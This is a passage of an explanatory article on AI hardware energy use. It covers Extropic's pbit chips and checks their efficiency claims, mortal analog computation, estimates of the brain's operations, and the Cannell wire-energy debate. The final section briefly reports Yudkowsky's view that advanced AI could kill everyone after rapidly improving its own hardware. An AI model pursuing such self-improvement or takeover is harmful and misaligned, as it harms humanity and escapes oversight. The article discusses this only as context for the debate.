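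Whitelam's other simulation generates images. He let pictures of digits degrade into noise and trained the connections to make the reverse process as likely as possible. He showed that this training also minimises the heat that the computer releases while creating a picture. He trained it on only three digits, and some of the generated images mixed more than one of them.

Extropic, a start-up in San Francisco, makes thermodynamic circuits from ordinary transistors. Its basic element is the pbit, which switches randomly between −1 and 1. A voltage sets how often each value occurs, and connected pbits change each other's odds. The average value of a pbit is

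average = tanh(weighted sum of its neighbours)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Averaging many samples of one pbit therefore gives a weighted sum and a nonlinear function together, much like an artificial neuron. The random error of the average falls with the square root of the number of samples, so each extra bit of precision takes four times as many samples, the same fourfold cost as in analog multiplication.

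*An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues, 2025) proposed a computer of this type for generating images. According to Tkachenko, the design would match a GPU on an image benchmark with about 10,000 times less energy, and each pbit update takes about 2 fJ. That is about 50,000 times his minimum for one activation. The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use* notes that the results come from simulations and one tested random-number circuit, and that nobody has yet shown how to scale the design up.

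### Extropic's hundredfold claim

In September 2026, Extropic's *Z1T* claimed more than 100 times the energy efficiency of GPUs on small models similar to transformers. The design combines Extropic's Z1 chip, which has 269,568 pbits, with an FPGA, a reconfigurable digital chip. Each pbit connects to only 16 others, so each output of a Z1T layer depends on 4 inputs instead of 512. The model also replaces standard attention with a simpler form.

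Extropic trained the models and measured how fast an H100 runs one of them, but it calculated all the energy figures. It projected Z1's energy, 13 fJ per sample, from tests of similar pbits on its earlier chip X0. Extropic's *Thermodynamic Hardware* describes X0 as an early 2025 prototype that samples from simple probability distributions. Extropic calculated the FPGA's share from assumed values for each operation, and the H100's energy from its rated peak and an assumption about how busy it is.

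Extropic's total for the Z1 system is 294.5 nanojoules per token, and the FPGA uses 97% of it. The headline 139-fold gain over the H100 assumes that the H100 runs at 10% of its peak, and at full use the gain is 14-fold. Both figures leave out the energy used by the final layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, and by moving data between the chips.

*Thermalizing Stochastic Programs*, a related 2026 paper, gives a way to estimate the first omission. It finds that reading or writing a pbit takes roughly 1,000 times as much energy as updating it. At 13 fJ per update, a read would take about 13 pJ. Extropic's timing figures imply that the FPGA reads about 82,000 samples per token, so the reads would use 1.1 microjoules per token, more than three times the published total.

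The final layer is an even larger omission. Extropic estimates that running it on the FPGA raises the total to 136.4 microjoules. The table's calculation of the same layer's energy on the H100 assumes a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-2's.

| What the comparison covers | Z1 system | H100 at 10% of peak | H100 at full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.29 µJ | 40.9 µJ (139-fold gain) | 4.1 µJ (14-fold gain) |
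| With reads from Z1 | 1.4 µJ | 40.9 µJ (30-fold gain) | 4.1 µJ (3-fold gain) |
| With reads and the final layer | about 137 µJ | 132 µJ (no gain) | 13 µJ (a tenfold loss) |

Extropic gives the H100's energy use as 0.177 pJ per operation and labels the figure as 32-bit, but it matches the chip's 8-bit rating with zero-skipping. At 16 bits without skipping, the H100 would use four times as much, so correcting the figure favours Extropic. Extropic points out that a GPU or another accelerator could run the final layer instead of the FPGA.

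The comparison is also skewed because the H100 calculates as if every connection existed. With 4 inputs per output, Z1T uses at most about 90,000 weights outside the final layer, while the H100 multiplies by 11.55 million, nearly all of them zero. The published total is at least 3 pJ per weight used, more than the H100's 1.4 pJ per MAC at its 16-bit peak. Most of the claimed gain therefore comes from skipping the zeros.

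A fairer test would use the smallest ordinary model that predicts text as well as Z1T. On a fully busy H100, a model with about 830,000 weights outside the final layer would use the same 294.5 nanojoules. Extropic's training runs suggest that each operation adds more to quality in an ordinary dense model than in a sparse one. The company expects larger gains from future chips that do the FPGA's work themselves.

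### Weights that belong to one device

A digital gate restores its output to a 0 or 1, so small differences between chips don't build up, and every copy of a model computes the same thing. Analog devices don't have this step, so if the weights are the exact shape of a piece of glass or the properties of individual transistors, two devices from the same factory will give somewhat different answers.

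Geoffrey Hinton coined the term mortal computation for computing on hardware where each device needs its own weights, which become useless when the device fails. In a passage quoted by Wright and colleagues, he argues that mortal computation "may be the only option" for running a trillion-weight network on a few watts. Precise manufacturing and constant correction of signals take energy and space, so the most efficient hardware might do without them. The device would then need a way to learn without anyone knowing its exact properties, and Hinton says the whole idea depends on finding one.

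Digital hardware may get closer to this power level than his argument implies. At HC1's 1.5 pJ per weight, a trillion-weight network would use 1.5 joules per token, so 3 watts would produce two tokens a second. But storing the weights would take 125 chips of HC1's size, and if each leaked 1 watt while idle, together they would use 125 watts. A passive block of glass doesn't leak, although its lasers and detectors would need power.

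The main drawback of mortal computation is that nobody can copy the trained network. A company trains a digital model once and then loads the same weights onto thousands of chips. Tkachenko points out that this copying takes almost no energy and that physically trained networks have no equivalent. In theory, writing the weights takes little energy, a few kT per weight, or about a billionth of a joule for 65 billion weights. But showing each device enough examples to train it would take much longer than copying a file. Tkachenko uses 15 trillion training tokens for a large modern model. At Wright and colleagues' 100 nanoseconds per inference, passing that many tokens through a single tube would take 17 days.

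Correcting a device that is almost right would be much faster. A billion passes through the tube would take under two minutes and 100 kilojoules. Calculating the correct answers on GPUs, at 1 joule each, would take about 280 kilowatt-hours, but the factory could reuse the answers for every tube. Correction works only if adjusting a small set of weights can repair the errors, and nobody has tested that at close to this scale.

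Devices that differ also can't pool what they learn. Digital copies can train on different data and then combine their weight changes, but a change that helps one analog device could harm another. Testing is also harder, because a safety test on one device doesn't fully cover the rest. Wright and colleagues add that radiation and temperature changes would gradually alter each device, and they suggest regular inspections like those for cars.

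They also see some advantages. A model that can't change much after manufacture is harder to tamper with, and people could review each new generation before releasing it. The differences between devices might even be useful if a digital program learned which devices handle which questions best and sent each question to the right one.

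## The brain as evidence of what is possible

Unlike the glass tube and the spring network, which exist only as calculations and simulations, the human brain is a real system that stores its weights where it uses them. It runs on about 20 watts, a thirty-fifth of an H100's power. In *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (2026), Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues write that brains learn and reason with orders of magnitude less energy than modern AI systems. Many people infer that chips could also use far less energy.

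This follows only if the brain performs a very large number of useful operations a second, each comparable to a MAC. The brain's power use is fairly certain. *Information Thermodynamics*, a review, gives 10 to 20 watts. The number of operations is uncertain by a factor of at least a hundred, so the brain could be far more energy-efficient than today's chips or only level with them.

### Counting the brain's operations

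Neurons send each other electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along the neuron's output fibre, the axon, to junctions with other neurons, called synapses. There it triggers the release of chemicals that raise or lower the next neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. That strength works like a weight, so one spike arriving at one synapse is roughly one MAC.

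Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how much computing would be enough to match the brain. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he estimates that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events a second. He allows 1 to 100 floating-point operations per event, in case a synapse does more than a simple multiplication, for a total of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

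Other estimates are higher. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* cites an equivalent of at least 10^17 operations a second but warns against taking the analogy with computers literally. An article from NIST, the US standards institute, gives 10^18. One way to get such numbers is to count an update at every synapse every millisecond, which for 10^14 synapses makes 10^17 updates a second. But nearly all synapses are silent in any given millisecond. Counting only synaptic events follows the rule for mixture-of-experts models, where only active weights count.

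Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computation by scaling up from parts that computers can imitate. One old estimate for the retina assumes that it only detects edges and motion, and scales to 10^12 to 10^15 operations a second for the whole brain. Estimates based on neural networks that predict the retina's actual output scale to 10^16 to 10^20. He gives these results less weight, and thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough. The brain's real work could be equivalent to much less, since he is judging only what would be enough.

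### The brain on the common yardstick

Dividing 20 watts by 10^13 events a second gives 2 pJ per event. Dividing it by 10^15 gives 20 fJ.

| System | Energy per weight used | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, 10^13 events a second | 2 pJ | The whole brain |
| Brain, 10^14 events a second | 0.2 pJ | The whole brain |
| Brain, 10^15 events a second | 0.02 pJ | The whole brain |
| B200 running Qwen 3 32B | 4.7 pJ | The GPU, measured |
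| HC1 | 1.5 pJ | The card, from Taalas's figures |
| H100 at its 16-bit peak | 1.4 pJ | The chip, rated |
| Rubin at its 4-bit peak | 0.1 pJ | The chip, rated |
| Ho and colleagues' CMOS limit, 4 bits | 0.0004 pJ | Arithmetic only, estimated |

HC1 uses slightly less energy per weight than the brain at the lowest event count and 75 times more at the highest. The brain is therefore evidence that chips could improve by a factor of thousands only if each synaptic event does the work of many MACs. If each event did the work of 100 operations at the highest event count, each operation would take 0.2 fJ, almost exactly Ho and colleagues' limit for a 4-bit operation.

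Comparing energy per token avoids the problem of counting synapses. A person typing 40 words a minute produces about 0.9 tokens a second, so a 20-watt brain uses about 22 joules per token. The B200 used 0.15 joules, about 150 times less. The brain's 20 watts also go to seeing, moving the hands and keeping its cells alive. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) reports that an effortful task raises the brain's energy use by only about 5%, or 1 watt. Counting only that extra watt gives about 1.1 joules per token, still seven times the GPU's figure. However, the person may write something that a 32-billion-weight model could not.

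### Where the brain's energy goes

The 5% figure suggests that most of the 20 watts is a standing cost, rather like leakage in a chip. *Postsynaptic Potential Energy as Determinant of Synaptic Plasticity* says that neurons use 75 to 80% of the brain's energy and divides their share like this:

| Use | Share of the neurons' energy |
|---|---|
| Synaptic transmission | 44% |
| Housekeeping, such as repairing the cell | 25% |
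| Spikes | 16% |
| Keeping up the resting voltage | 15% |

Housekeeping may use more energy than this. *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain* reports that about 45% of the brain's baseline energy use remained when researchers blocked the molecular pump on which all signalling depends.

An early energy budget gave spikes a much larger share, 47%. The review *Synapses* explains that this budget was based on the giant axons of squid, which waste more energy than vertebrate axons. Another review, *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, reports that the sodium entering a neuron during a spike is only 25% above the theoretical minimum. Neurons seem to waste little energy, given that they signal with voltage pulses along membranes.

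None of these budgets separates computing from communicating, because synaptic transmission involves both. Levy and Calvert separate them for the cerebral cortex in *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*. They count spikes and the release of chemicals at synapses as communication, and find that communication takes 3.5 watts and computation 0.1 watts. The brain doesn't fetch weights from a distant memory, so this 35-fold difference comes from sending activations around. In Liu and colleagues' hardwired design, the weight array similarly takes only a small part of the power.

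### Cannell's argument from wires

If communication dominates, the least energy a wire can use matters a great deal. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell argued that physics sets this minimum and that the brain is within about a factor of ten of it. His estimate has four steps:

1. A signal has to stand out from thermal noise. A bit that holds 0.1 electronvolts of energy fails about one time in a hundred, so a reliable bit needs about 1 electronvolt, or 0.16 aJ.
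2. A wire is like a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and a bit loses its energy in every tile it crosses. This comes to about 100 fJ per bit per millimetre at 1 volt, or 10 fJ at 0.1 volts.
3. The brain has roughly a billion metres of wiring carrying about 10 bits a second. At 100 fJ per millimetre, this takes about 1 watt.
4. A synapse multiplies in analog. A precision of 8 bits takes about 100,000 charged particles, which adds 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain.

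The total is 1 to 2 watts, and Cannell takes the brain's actual power as about 10.

The tile model in the second step makes the energy of a wire look like a law of nature. Cannell's best evidence for the model was that it agrees with measurements of wires in real chips, which use 10 to 100 fJ per bit per millimetre. The model also implies a capacitance of one electron charge per volt for every 1.23 nanometres of wire. This is close to the capacitance of an ordinary cable, and he thought it almost impossible that the match was a coincidence.

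But the match depends on choosing 1 volt, because the tile's length is the wavelength of an electron accelerated through that voltage. At 0.1 volts the wavelength is 3.9 nanometres, and the same formula gives about three times the capacitance. The capacitance of a real metal wire doesn't change with the voltage.

### The replies

The user DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that moving a bit doesn't erase it. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy. Reliability doesn't have to use extra energy either, if the machine recovers the energy of its signals after use. A machine also doesn't have to multiply in analog. DaemonicSigil put the minimum for a digital 8-bit multiplication at 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's synapse.

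All three points are correct as physics, and Landauer's principle does not imply a minimum energy per millimetre. But 0.32 electronvolts is only the energy needed to erase the 16 input bits. Ho and colleagues' limit for an ordinary chip implies about 1.7 fJ for an 8-bit MAC, or more than 10,000 electronvolts. Cannell's figure for a synapse is therefore reasonable for a conventional machine, if synapses really need 8 bits. He cites measurements of about 5 bits, which would cut the energy 64-fold if each bit removed reduces it fourfold, although he expects the most precise synapses to dominate the average.

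Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional, irreversible computers, and agreed to say so in future. This narrower claim still depends on the tile model, and the physicist Steven Byrnes disputed that model directly in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023).

Byrnes pointed out that when the voltage at one end of a short wire rises, the whole wire rises almost together, so neighbouring sections never hold different bits and nothing is copied or erased along the way. Chip wires use a lot of energy because they run at the voltage that transistors need to switch, about 500 millivolts. A signal on a wire would be distinguishable from the noise at about 0.7 millivolts. Since the energy grows with the square of the voltage, wires could in principle use about a million times less energy.

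Byrnes's explanation also accounts for the agreement with real chips. A wire's capacitance per millimetre hardly varies between designs, and charging it to 500 millivolts takes roughly 10 fJ per bit per millimetre. Getting below this would take tiny voltage converters at every transistor, or switches that work at a millivolt. He thinks some of these could work but doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon.

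The millionfold figure applies only to fairly long wires. On a very short wire, thermal noise makes the voltage fluctuate by about √(kT/C), where C is the capacitance. For the H100's average wire, which is 240 nanometres long, the fluctuation is about 9 millivolts. A signal 20 times as large would be about 190 millivolts, which would reduce the energy only about sevenfold compared with a 500-millivolt signal.

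Another user, spxtr, gave a counterexample that uses existing technology. In a calculation reproduced in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, spxtr worked out what would happen to a 1-watt signal at 5 gigahertz sent through 100 metres of commercial coaxial cable. The cable would turn 0.906 watts into heat, and the remaining 0.094 watts could carry up to 160 billion bits a second. That is 0.05 to 0.06 fJ per bit per millimetre, almost 200 times below Cannell's lowest figure. The calculation assumes an ideal receiver and ignores the electronics at both ends. The cable is also too thick to fit on a chip, but it still works as a counterexample because a physical minimum for every ordinary wire has to hold for thick ones too.

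Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had organised a prize for checking Cannell's claims, gave awards to DaemonicSigil, Byrnes, spxtr and Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the CMOS estimate. Oldenziel, who calls himself a layman on the subject, had given a talk promoting Cannell's view, but he now wrote that the tile model "seems likely invalid".

### How far the brain is from the physical minimum

A synaptic event uses 20 fJ to 2 pJ, which is 7 million to 700 million times the Landauer limit for one bit. Levy and Calvert find that neurons compute about 10^8 times less efficiently than the ideal. The physicist David Wolpert expected that sending a bit along an axon would be very far from theoretical limits, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020).

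Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Achieves 79% Energy Efficiency* reports a theory that the brain uses only 1.26 times the energy required by the Landauer limit. If so, a brain running on 20 watts would erase about 5 × 10^21 bits a second, or at least 5 million for every synaptic event. Nothing known about synapses suggests that they process so much information.

Noise may still explain much of the gap. A 2025 physics talk, *Overcoming thermal fluctuations requires large energetic costs for biological computation*, argued that signalling between neurons takes at least a million times kT per bit because cells have to overcome thermal fluctuations. If so, Cannell was partly right about the brain. Its energy use might be close to the minimum for a machine built from cells, which tells engineers little about machines that aren't.

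### Why the participants cared

Cannell was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone and had claimed that the brain is about a million times less efficient than physics allows. If so, an AI that had only just matched human abilities might design better hardware and soon get a million times more computation from the same power. Cannell argued that if the brain is near the limit, an AI as efficient as the brain would already have made most of the possible gains, so progress would be slower.

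Several commenters replied that an AI could become powerful without efficient hardware, by running on more chips or using better software. One estimated that the electricity for an AI that matched a person would cost about $2,000 a year, a tiny fraction of a salary. Cannell estimated that such an AI would draw about a kilowatt on GPUs, 100 times as much as a brain, and agreed that the extra power wouldn't matter much. But he objected that manufacturing more chips takes time. He also thought his evidence left limited room for better software, though he called this argument "softer and less quantitative".

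Cannell's conclusion about conventional hardware partly holds even without the tile model, because Ho and colleagues' limit leaves ordinary chips far less than a millionfold gain. But Forethought forecasts that better chips of the current kind will add less to the growth in computing than either better software or making more chips. The brain's efficiency has no direct bearing on how many chips factories could make, and it is only weak evidence of how much software could improve.
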